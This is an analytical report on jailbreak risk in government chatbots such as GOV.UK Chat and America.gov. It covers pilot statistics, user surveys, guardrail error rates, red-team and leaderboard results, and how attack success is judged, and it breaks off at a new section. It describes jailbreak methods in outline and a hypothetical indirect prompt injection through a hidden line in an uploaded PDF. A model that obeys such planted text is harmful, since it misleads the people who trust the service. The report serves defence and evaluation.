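The Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts, all blocked, among the 26,508 questions in its two pilots. That is about 1.9% of questions, if each attempt was a single question.

GDS didn't explain how it counted the attempts. The simplest method would be to count the questions that failed the input guardrail's jailbreak check. But a 100% success rate would then be true by definition, because attacks that the guardrail missed wouldn't be counted at all.

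The count could also be too high. If the guardrail wrongly failed 1% of ordinary questions, about 260 of the 508 "attempts" were harmless. But on the same assumption about the method, the guardrail failed only 1.9% of all questions, so its false positive rate was below 2% even if nearly all of the 508 were mistakes.

GDS staff also scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot, together about 9% of everything users asked. A reviewer would almost certainly have noticed abuse or weapons instructions in an answer, but GDS published accuracy figures from its evaluations, not a count of harmful answers. The app review also covered only questions within the chatbot's scope, which excludes much of what an attacker would ask.

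The 1.9% might not hold in everyday use either. The pilots' users had agreed to try an experimental tool, and GDS's post on jailbreaking had told the public that open testing would help it find vulnerabilities, which some people may have taken as an invitation to try jailbreaking the chatbot.

The pilots are still mildly reassuring for ordinary users, because GDS's account of more than 26,000 questions includes no harmful answer. Although all 508 jailbreak attempts failed, the pilots are much weaker evidence about determined attackers, because it is unclear how skilled those attempts were.

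### How many people try

Grosse and Ebert found that trying to get around a chatbot's refusals is common. Of 906 UK adults who used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week, 28% had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. To find these users, they screened 3,270 adults in June and July 2024, a sample chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of those screened, 1,166 (36%) used a chatbot at least weekly, and 906 remained after dropouts and quality checks.

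The 28% is 231 of the 834 people whose answers about refusals appear in the results, or about 25% of all 906. Only 351 people reported ever having had a refusal, so roughly two-thirds of them tried to get past one. Trying to get past a refusal seems to be the normal reaction among people who use chatbots regularly.

Their motives were mostly mild. Respondents could give more than one reason, and 129 said they were exploring what the chatbot could do, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. The questionnaire didn't ask what information they wanted, so the last group could include people planning a crime as well as people doing research for a crime novel.

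About 32% of the men in the sample had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, compared with 16% of the women, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried. But when Grosse and Ebert put these traits and several others into a regression model, none of them significantly predicted who had tried, so a public body would have little success identifying likely attackers from their profiles.

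"Typical" and "adversarial" therefore better describe what someone is doing at the time than a type of person. The same person might ask GOV.UK Chat about childcare in the morning and try to make it write a rude poem in the evening.

The survey relied on people's memories and honesty, and it covered general-purpose chatbots, which people use for fun far more often than they do government websites. Users of GOV.UK Chat also have to sign in. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, GDS uses a code from the sign-in to group each person's conversations. Some people who would provoke ChatGPT may not want to do it while logged in to a government account.

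### Shares of people and shares of questions

The survey's 28% is a share of people, while the pilots' 1.9% is a share of questions, and the two can differ widely even within one group. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot 500 questions in a year, and 28 of them each try three times to get past a refusal. Then 28% of the people have tried, but only 84 of the 50,000 questions, or 0.17%, are attempts. The share of people who have ever tried can also only rise over time, because anyone who tries once stays in the count.

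The share of users who tried to jailbreak the chatbot depends on how many attempts each person made. The pilots together had 10,777 users. If a different person made each of the 508 attempts, 4.7% of users tried. But the paid attackers in Guo and colleagues' experiment averaged 33 attempts per task against one model and 52 against another. At those rates, 10 to 15 people could have made all 508 attempts, or about 0.1% of users.

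The right response depends on how many people are behind the attempts. GDS could block or slow down a dozen persistent accounts, but it couldn't sensibly do that to one in twenty users for typing something silly once. Since GDS can now group conversations by user, it could publish how many people made the attempts as well as the total number of attempts.

### What attacks look like in practice

People who attack chatbots mostly write much like everyone else, according to Creo and colleagues. They studied 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. Most were with general-purpose chatbots, but about 78,000 came from events at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where participants tried to break models. They classed 36,288 conversations as successful jailbreaks and 73,941 as unsuccessful ones, together 5% of the total. That share isn't a useful estimate for a government chatbot, partly because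 the data include the hacking events and partly because another collection came from a site that encouraged users to share their "wildest" conversations.

For the main comparison, Creo and colleagues took a more balanced sample of 103,981 conversations and measured the complexity of the text in 12 ways. These included its length, the variety of its vocabulary, how much software could compress it and how predictable it was to a small language model. They compared the groups using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

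δ = P(a jailbreak message scores higher) − P(a normal message scores higher)

A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means the jailbreak message always scores higher. Across 36 comparisons, some of them between successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, the average was 0.016. Only three were larger than 0.15 in either direction. The largest was 0.20, for length, which means a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time.

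If this is right, jailbreaking doesn't take unusual skill with language, and a guardrail has to identify attacks by what messages mean, not by how long or strange they are.

Sorting the conversations by toxicity makes the finding less certain. It can count an angry taxpayer as a jailbreaker and a polite attacker as an ordinary user, and both errors make the two groups look more alike than they are. Attacks written to look innocent, such as requests scattered through computer code, are the most likely to be misclassified, and they may well be the most complex.

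Creo and colleagues think the results reflect a limit on human ingenuity, and that defenders can therefore catch up instead of facing an endless arms race. But people may also stop at the first simple trick that works. By the study's measure, about a third of the toxic conversations got a toxic reply, so many users didn't need anything more elaborate.

One result supports the idea of a limit. In the only collection that covers a long enough period, the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates to OpenAI's models. Users' messages didn't become noticeably more complex in response. But Creo and colleagues warn that the limit may not last, because researchers could publish more sophisticated attacks that anyone can copy.

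### Rare attacks and false positives

A guardrail that looks for jailbreak attempts relies partly on inferring what the user wants, which LLMs can do badly. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 609 real conversations with Lee Luda, a Korean companion chatbot, which users had posted on a fan forum. Human annotators had sorted the conversations by the user's purpose, such as extracting private information, testing the technology or just chatting. GPT-4 chose the same category as the humans only 38% of the time. It tended to mislabel other conversations as tests, and had particular trouble recognising the 300 in which the user was just chatting.

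GPT-4's task was harder than a guardrail's, because it had to choose among six categories and the annotators often disagreed. Current models would probably do better. But a bias towards suspicion is a serious error in a public service, because nearly all of its users are innocent.

Suppose a government chatbot receives 10,000 questions, of which 200 are attacks, which is close to the rate in GDS's pilots. The table compares three guardrails that each catch 95% of attacks but wrongly block different shares of ordinary questions.

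| Ordinary questions wrongly blocked | Attacks stopped, out of 200 | Ordinary questions blocked, out of 9,800 | Ordinary questions as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| 1% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 13.8% | 190 | 1,352 | 88% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, about a third of the questions the guardrail blocks are ordinary ones. Patil's simulated government defence had a rate of 13.8% before graded responses were added. At that rate, the guardrail blocks about seven ordinary questions for every attack it stops.

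In general, if p is the share of questions that are attacks, d the share of attacks the guardrail catches and f the share of ordinary questions it wrongly blocks, then

ordinary share of blocked questions = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

The share of blocked people who are innocent rises as attacks become rarer. With 20 attacks in the 10,000 questions, the guardrail with the 1% rate would stop 19 attacks and block about 100 ordinary questions, so 84% of the people it blocked would be innocent. To predict this share, a deployer needs to know how common attacks are on its own service as well as how the guardrail performed in testing, because many test sets are half attacks and half harmless questions.

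Making a guardrail less sensitive usually means missing more attacks. Suppose GDS could cut false positives from 1% to 0.1%, but detection fell from 95% to 90%. Of the 10,000 questions, 88 more ordinary ones would get through, along with 10 more attacks. Many public bodies would accept that trade if the attackers wanted a limerick about the chancellor, but they probably wouldn't if the attackers wanted weapons instructions. A deployer therefore has good reason to set a different threshold for each rule.

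The harm from a false positive depends on what the person does next. Someone who rewords the question loses a few seconds. Others will give up or phone the department, and users in GDS's pilots reported avoiding a phone call as one of the benefits.

### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

A typical user is much more likely to get a wrong or incomplete answer than to see the result of a jailbreak. GDS's latest accuracy figure for GOV.UK Chat is 90%. The failure rate of about 10% is less serious than it sounds, because GDS's assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the answers that fail simply leave out part of what the user asked.

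People asked more than 15,000 questions in the first seven weeks of the live service. If the chatbot had answered them with 90% accuracy, about 1,500 answers would have been inaccurate. At the rate seen in the pilots, those questions would have included fewer than 300 jailbreak attempts, most or all of them blocked.

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave wrong answers to ordinary questions. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners check local rules, and built it on Microsoft's cloud platform. In 2024, reporters from the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY tested it with questions a business owner or landlord might ask. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also said that shops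 could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

Following the advice would have meant breaking the law. Unlike typical users, the reporters were looking for mistakes, but they didn't need to trick the chatbot to find them. Under GDS's approach, its output guardrail should block advice on anything illegal. By that standard, MyCity gave harmful output in response to everyday questions, so GDS's assurance can't be true of government chatbots in general.

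It may still be true of GOV.UK Chat, which uses newer models and restricts its answers to published guidance. The reporting on MyCity also doesn't establish how often ordinary visitors received illegal advice or whether anyone acted on it.

The city kept the chatbot online after its problems became public. According to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams defended the decision while conceding that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas". The city corrected some answers, appeared to further limit which questions the chatbot would accept, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. Visitors eventually had to accept its limitations before using it.

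Warnings like these are of limited use to the people who most need them. Someone who asks what the minimum wage is doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell when the chatbot gets it wrong. GOV.UK Chat's links to its source pages help more, because users who follow them can check the answer.

In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and suggested cutting it to save money while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. Bad answers to ordinary questions had been enough to discredit the service, and The Markup doesn't mention jailbreaking as a reason for the closure.

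America.gov has also made mistakes on health questions, where mistakes matter. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other topics around the time of its launch and found that it got some right and some wrong.

### Mistaken refusals

Ordinary users also fail to get answers they should have had. GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered, about six times the share of pilot questions that GDS counted as jailbreak attempts. GDS attributes some of these failures to unclear questions and hasn't published how many were due to guardrails.

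America.gov's refusals of political questions were also inconsistent. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the refusals began while President Trump was still speaking at the launch. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the next morning the chatbot refused to tell one Axios reporter who had won the 2020 election, saying it did not provide political commentary, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time Axios published the story that day, the first reporter was getting answers again.

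Experts gave Lotz several possible explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, said that a model may, by chance, treat a borderline question as too political one time and not the next. The two models behind the site might also handle such questions differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that it could be chance but said the guardrails might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. The agency that runs the site did not immediately respond to questions about its guardrails, so outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

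Axios also found that different wordings of a question sometimes got different results. Someone who rewords a refused question about the election and gets an answer has jailbroken the chatbot if the government meant it to refuse, but has only worked around an error if the refusal was a mistake. An ordinary user who wants to know who won can't tell whether the refusal was intended and has no particular reason to care.

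Mistaken refusals could also inflate a count of jailbreak attempts. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about two-thirds of the people who had encountered a refusal tried to get past it. So a chatbot that often refuses legitimate questions will receive many reworded ones, and a guardrail may well classify some of these as attacks.

### Text planted in sources

GDS's assurance also overlooks indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker and the person who sees the harmful output are different people.

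Many people already use chatbots in a way that would allow this. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 39% of people who used chatbots at work and 35% of those who used them in their free time had shared material they hadn't created. Most of it was text, but documents and images were also common. The material was presumably harmless in nearly every case, and Grosse and Ebert note that real exploits still seem to be rare.

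Suppose someone receives a letter from a company that offers to handle their benefits claim for a fee. They upload it to America.gov as a PDF and ask whether they need the company's help. A hidden line in the PDF tells the model to say yes. If the model follows this instruction, the user sees the company recommended on a government website, even though they did nothing unusual.

An attacker could also try to plant text in the chatbot's sources. America.gov draws on about 29,000 government websites. If these include pages where agencies publish letters or comments from the public, an outsider could get text onto one of them without hacking anything. GOV.UK Chat is less exposed, but its users could still paste a suspicious message into a question.

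Planted text is hard to catch by looking for hostile users, because asking whether a letter is genuine isn't suspicious. The deployer has to treat the document itself as untrusted and check what the model does with it.

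## What tests show about the remaining exposure

None of the 508 jailbreak attempts that the Government Digital Service (GDS) counted in its pilots succeeded. This result can rule out a high success rate but not a low one. If an attack on GOV.UK Chat worked once in every thousand tries, there would still be about a 60% chance that 508 tries would all fail.

### What 508 failures can rule out

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all 508 fail is then

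(1 − p)^508

Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.59%, which is the 95% upper bound. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at about 3/n after n failures and no successes, which here is 3/508, or 0.6%.

The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. But if a service received a million questions with the same share of jailbreak attempts as the pilots, about 19,200 would be attempts, and up to about 113 of those could succeed at a rate consistent with the pilot results. The same calculation gives up to about two successes for the 15,000 questions that people asked in the live service's first seven weeks. GDS would need around 30,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

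The calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, that future attackers will resemble the pilots' attackers, and that GDS would have noticed every success. The table shows how the bound changes under different assumptions about the 508 attempts.

| Assumption | Failures that count | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 508 were independent attacks | 508 attempts | 0.6% of attempts |
| About 260 were harmless questions that a guardrail misread | 248 attempts | 1.2% of attempts |
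| Only the app pilot is relevant, and it had its proportional share of attempts | 51 attempts | 5.7% of attempts |
| Twelve people made all the attempts | 12 people | 22% of attackers |

It is doubtful that the attempts were independent, because one person may have tried the same trick many times. If a guardrail detects a trick, the twentieth failed attempt to use it adds almost no information. If there were only a dozen attackers, the pilots would show that 12 people failed, and more than a fifth of similar people might still succeed.

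The chatbot also has to stay the same for the bound to carry over. The Government Digital Service changed it considerably between the pilots but gives one total for both. The app pilot tested a version closer to the live one, but only a tenth of the questions came from that pilot.

Complete detection is the hardest assumption to check. GDS staff scored 1,084 answers from the web pilot by hand, which provides a rough check that doesn't depend on the input guardrail. If staff chose those answers at random and none was harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.28% for harmful answers, or about 66 of the 23,838 answers in that pilot. If 66 successful attempts were missed and 508 were blocked, about 11% of attempts would have worked.

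Nothing suggests that this happened. The Government Digital Service said before the web pilot that its team would monitor the system throughout, and it describes automated monitoring that flags possible safety problems for people to review. If the chatbot had given dozens of abusive answers, they would probably have come to light, but a harmless poem or a mild political opinion could easily have gone unnoticed.

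### What persistence adds

A low success rate per attempt is little protection against someone who keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. At 0.6%, the highest rate consistent with the pilots' results, the attacker's chance reaches 50% after about 118 attempts. The paid attackers in Guo and colleagues' experiment averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model, which would give them a 26% chance at the 0.6% rate.

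Repeating the same jailbreak prompt can work because a model chooses its words partly by chance. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested four models with basic jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, the models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers made the same attack five times in a row. If the five tries were independent, a 37% chance of success on each would give a 90% chance that at least one succeeded. Those models are now old, but the same calculation applies to any model whose answers vary.

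Attackers can succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from refusals, and less often if they resend a blocked prompt to a guardrail that gives the same verdict every time, since it will block every copy.

Attackers' skill may therefore matter more than the number of attempts. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and make them perform illicit tasks. About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, producing more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable. If attempts on GOV.UK Chat had succeeded at that rate, the chance of 508 failures in a row would have been about one in 50 million. So either GOV.UK Chat was much harder to break than those models, its attackers were much less capable, or GDS missed some successes. The pilot results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

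### How long specialists need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work on more than 30 advanced systems. To test safeguards, the institute's specialists pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's policies. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested this way.

The answers obtained through these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, two elaborate disguises made Claude much worse at a science test. A successful jailbreak therefore doesn't guarantee a competent answer, though the institute's specialists generally got one.

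The attacks have become harder to find, at least for the best-defended models. Davies compared two systems on requests about biological misuse. One took ten minutes to break and the other more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold rise. The institute credits extra layers of protection, including refusal training that makes models reason about safety policies, classifiers that monitor conversations, and quicker fixes for universal jailbreaks.

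The 40-fold rise was measured on one pair of systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems. Even within a protected subject, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. The institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and requests a tester chooses.

The two times also measure different kinds of work, since the expert broke the earlier system with a published attack but had to invent a new one for the later system. If the inventor of a new attack publishes it, other people can use it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. The seven hours therefore measure only the first break, and later ones may take much less time.

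### What an attack costs

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the American non-profit research group FAR.AI, measures robustness in money. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into basic techniques and built software to recombine them. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, asking for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

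FAR.AI calculated what an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. The figure for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyber attacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its software would probably cost more than $14,000.

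This result is consistent with the institute's finding that it could break every system it tested, because FAR.AI's software recombined existing techniques, while the institute's experts could invent new ones. Even at $500 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $3,500, so a skilled person might break a model for less than FAR.AI's figure suggests. FAR.AI assumes a low-effort attacker, and it found that expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. It also deliberately left some attacks out of the test.

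The ranking matters to governments because their chatbots use these model families. America.gov uses Grok and Gemini, and GOV.UK Chat uses Claude. But a public body may run a different version from the one FAR.AI tested, and its own guardrails may stop an attack that works on the model. A $58 jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is a good reason to test America.gov, but it doesn't show that the same attack would work there.

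Newer models still fail some tests of this kind. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. Some of the attacks come from public competitions, and the company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The November 2026 estimates for requests for help with chemical weapons were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's estimate for biological weapons was 6.2%.

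If attempts were independent, which they probably aren't, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards after about 49 attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's after about 12. Attacks on Astra succeed 1.4% of the time on average, but that could be because a few attacks nearly always work or because many rarely do. In the first case, an attacker who knows an effective attack would usually need only one attempt, while attackers who don't know one might never succeed.

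A model with no known universal jailbreak can still have a measurable break rate, because one broken request is enough for Gray Swan's measure. That measure is closer to what worries a public body, which could suffer from a single bad answer.

A model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so robustness scores have to be read alongside a measure of usefulness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that covers both. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques, and also measures how reliably models answer harmless requests.

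MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, separates attacks from ordinary failures in another way. Its jailbreak benchmark records how often a system gives acceptable answers to plain harmful requests, applies widely known jailbreaks, and measures again:

resilience gap = acceptable rate without attack − acceptable rate under attack

A system that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points. One that falls from 60% to 58% has a gap of only two points but is much less safe, so a deployer would need to see both rates.

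### Why weapons tests transfer poorly

Most of these results concern requests for help with weapons and cyber attacks, where a successful jailbreak could be catastrophic. Developers protect models most heavily against such requests, so a model that scores well on these tests may still be jailbroken into giving the political opinions and personal advice that a public body wants to prevent.

Weapons requests are also easier to separate from legitimate ones. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can more easily prevent misuse of a subject that has few harmless uses. Hardly anyone needs instructions for making a nerve agent, but many people have honest questions about elections or tax penalties. If GOV.UK Chat blocked all political questions, it would also block questions about how to register to vote.

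The measures of success differ too. FAR.AI doesn't count a jailbreak as universal if it works on only half of the weapons requests in a subject, but the same success rate would be unacceptable if the requests were for insults. Weapons instructions are dangerous only if they are correct, while a government chatbot can do harm by making false statements.

Testing the model on weapons questions may therefore make a public body's service look safer than it is, because the model has little training against breaking the deployer's own rules. It may also make the service look more exposed than it is, because GOV.UK Chat has a router and guardrails that the model alone lacks.

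Lee, Kim and Whang (2025), in *SAIF*, describe a way to generate tests for the public sector, where they found a significant lack of suitable test data. Their list of risks includes discrimination, data breaches, propaganda, defamation and false information about benefits. The method has four stages. For example, a tester might:

1. Choose a specific risk, such as political manipulation.
2. Invent a scenario, such as a pensions chatbot that receives a request for a party leaflet.
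3. Apply a jailbreak technique, such as presenting the request as a joke.
4. Vary the form of the prompt, for instance by giving the chatbot a role or asking it to reason step by step.

People then rate the chatbot's output for the chosen risk. Lee and colleagues propose this method but report no results from it. They also warn that focusing too much on jailbreaks could slow a service down or make its output rules too strict.

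### Tests of complete chatbots

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, tested two chatbots before their public release. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is to send a chatbot messages and judge its replies without examining its components. The test therefore covers the combined effect of the model, system prompt, retrieved documents and guardrails.

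The agency first chose which outputs mattered to a government: undesirable content such as hate speech; specialised advice on law, medicine or finance; and political content. These concerns closely match GDS's rules for GOV.UK Chat.

Testers can switch parts of the list on or off for each service. A chatbot that teaches biology, for example, has to discuss medical subjects, so a test that penalised it for doing so would be useless.

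GovTech wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to make another 33,600 from them, an average of 21 for each basic prompt. An LLM judged whether the chatbots had refused. The safety score is the share of prompts that get a safe response, so it equals 100% minus the attack success rate.

If a chatbot handled all 33,600 variants safely, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate of unsafe responses at about 0.009%. That figure would be far too low, because the variants share the same 1,600 requests and a limited number of templates. The basic prompts alone would give a bound of 0.19%, which would apply only to attacks like those tested.

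Goh and colleagues test whether an average or reasonably knowledgeable user could break a chatbot with simple or common attacks. They stress that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk. A service with a poor score may still be fit for release, since measures outside the chatbot, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely. The pilot didn't include attacks that escalate over several messages, which the team planned to add later.

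The pilot exposed risks early enough for the development teams to deal with them before launch, and GovTech went on to build a shared testing platform called Litmus. The account of the pilot doesn't give the chatbots' scores, so readers can't tell from it how exposed they were.

The public evidence on GOV.UK Chat has a similar gap. In its October 2025 transparency record, the Government Digital Service reports that the AI Security Institute assessed the chatbot for jailbreaking and that an IT Health Check, a security test of the system, also covered jailbreaking. The chatbot was resilient overall in both assessments, but both results came with the caveat that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

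The institute's tests are better evidence about skilled attackers than the pilots are, because they were done by people whose job is to break models. But GDS didn't publish how many attacks they made, how long they spent, what they asked for, or whether any attack succeeded. "Resilient" could mean that the experts failed completely or that they succeeded only after a long effort.

The assessment isn't entirely independent either. The institute and GDS belong to the same government department, and GDS developed the guardrails in consultation with the institute's red team. Lloyd said in a March 2026 answer to Parliament that Anthropic, which supplies the model, also helped with the guardrails and the red teaming. This collaboration probably improved both the chatbot and the tests, but an outside team might try attacks that these organisations hadn't considered.

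GDS published the record on 7 October 2025, so the assessments can't cover any later change to the model, the prompts or the guardrails.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate depends on which answers count as successes, and researchers often let software decide. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the model that judged the answers.

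Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They attacked two of Meta's older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with 520 harmful requests each, using software-optimised strings of text. Eight automated judges evaluated the same 1,040 answers, and one of the researchers labelled them by hand. The table shows the human labels and the two automated judges that disagreed most about which model was weaker.

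| Judge | Success rate against Llama-2 | Success rate against Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 appears to be the safer of the two models when judged by the HarmBench classifier, a common research tool, but the less safe when judged by OpenAI's tool. Human labels show little difference between the models. The HarmBench result may be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

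The judges made different mistakes. HarmBench missed many answers that contained misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and it received each answer without the request. It flagged dozens of Llama-3's answers that the annotator considered harmless. Nearly all of these were refusals, and most were replies to requests about bombs or other weapons.

High overall agreement can hide such problems. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but 918 of those were clear failures. The judges disagreed about 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator considered successful attacks. The human labels are imperfect, since they come from one person who couldn't check every factual claim.

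Scoring rules can change the result even when the judge stays the same. One LLM judge rated answers from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3% when only a score of 5 did.

Many evaluators also don't check whether a harmful answer would work. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers in which models appeared to comply but gave deliberately wrong information. Five existing evaluation methods classed between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks.

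Wu and colleagues' alternative splits an answer into steps, then checks each step against web sources and whether the steps are in a feasible order. An LLM then scores how far someone following the steps could achieve the harmful aim. On three of four public benchmarks, the method rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of sampled answers that earlier evaluations had counted as successes. However, it still accepted 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers.

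This correction makes sense for weapons instructions, because a recipe that can't work is less dangerous than one that can, although either would embarrass a government whose chatbot produced it. The same correction could be a mistake for a public body's other concerns. If a user tricks GOV.UK Chat into promising everyone a tax refund, the promise is harmful because it is false, and a judge that required factual accuracy could discard the answer GDS most needed to find. Wu and colleagues present their method as an addition to tests of refusal and compliance with policy.

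Refusal is often a better criterion for a narrow public service. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that receives a question about self-harm. A kind and sensible reply would pass an ordinary safety classifier, but the operator may want the chatbot to avoid the subject. Software that detects refusals only by phrases such as "I cannot" can misjudge replies. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. Phrase matching counts this as a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal.

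The choice of criterion also affects how to read GDS's 508 failures. The Government Digital Service describes them as attempts to trick the chatbot into an "inappropriate or harmful response", which may not cover a harmless poem. If GDS knew of every attempt but recognised only a share s of the successes, the upper bound would rise from 3/n to about

3 / (s × n)

OpenAI's moderation tool caught 13 (27%) of the 48 successful jailbreaks that Wan and colleagues' annotator found. If GDS's checks caught the same share, the bound for GOV.UK Chat would be about 2.2% per attempt instead of 0.6%. GDS wrote its checks for its own rules, so they may well do much better, but it hasn't published how often they miss a bad answer.

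## What a successful jailbreak can do and how public bodies limit it

No test has ruled out a successful jailbreak of GOV.UK Chat, so GDS has to consider how much damage one could do. That depends mostly on what the chatbot can access. A jailbreak can affect people who have never used the chatbot if it can open records or submit forms, whereas one that can only restate public guidance would just produce bad text.

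In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* for civil servants, the UK Government considers the risk that an attacker gets an LLM chatbot on a government website to ignore its instructions. It rates the likelihood as high. It rates the impact as low if a single user sees the response and the consequences are minor, and high if the response harms someone.

### When the chatbot can only produce text

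When someone jailbreaks GOV.UK Chat, the result appears only on their own phone. To harm other people, they have to act on the text, publish it or get someone else to enter the same prompt.

In the Playbook's example, someone tricks a user who wants to pay a bill into entering an unsafe prompt, and the chatbot sends the user to a fraudulent payment site. A scammer could do this by advertising the prompt online as a way to get faster answers. The UK Government advises against linking to outside sites in a model's responses, and says deployers who include such links must filter out malicious addresses. Ordinary software can compare every link with a list of official sites, and this works whatever trick produced the answer. This comparison wouldn't catch a scammer's phone number or bank details, which would need separate checks.

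If a government chatbot is at least as hard to jailbreak as the alternatives, the dangerous instructions it can be made to give may matter less than they seem to, because people can get them elsewhere. A would-be poisoner could try the same jailbreak on another service that runs Claude, or download an open model that rarely refuses. GOV.UK Chat is also a poor choice for a criminal because users have to sign in and the Government Digital Service keeps their questions and the answers for 12 months. But a public body's chatbot could be the easier target if its hosting arrangement leaves out the classifiers that the model's developer runs on its own products.

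The argument fails for text that matters because of who seems to have written it. On the day America.gov launched, Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of its chatbot stating that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) quotes his comment, "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". The answer was accurate, and Schiff needed no jailbreak to get it. His joke depended on the answer coming from the administration's own website. A false answer obtained by a jailbreak could spread in the same way, with the prompt cropped out.

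A forger could make a similar image without using the chatbot, but a real jailbreak is more damaging because reporters can reproduce it and the government can't truthfully deny that its service wrote the text.

It isn't always clear whether a chatbot's answers are official government advice. In February 2026, the US government site realfood.gov told visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". After reporters asked, the site changed "Grok" to "AI" but kept the link to Grok. Government Executive (2026) noted that it was unclear whether users should treat Grok's answers as government recommendations.

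A leaked system prompt can make the next attack easier. The UK Government's *AI Insights* guidance, updated in March 2026, advises that defences shouldn't rely on secrecy, so GDS's other protections need to work even if its private prompts leak.

Jailbreaking can also waste public money. A user who gets past the deployer's steering can use the chatbot as a free general-purpose model, while the public body pays for every answer. The same guidance describes "denial of wallet", an attack that uses so much paid computation that the service is no longer viable.

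### When the chatbot can open records or take actions

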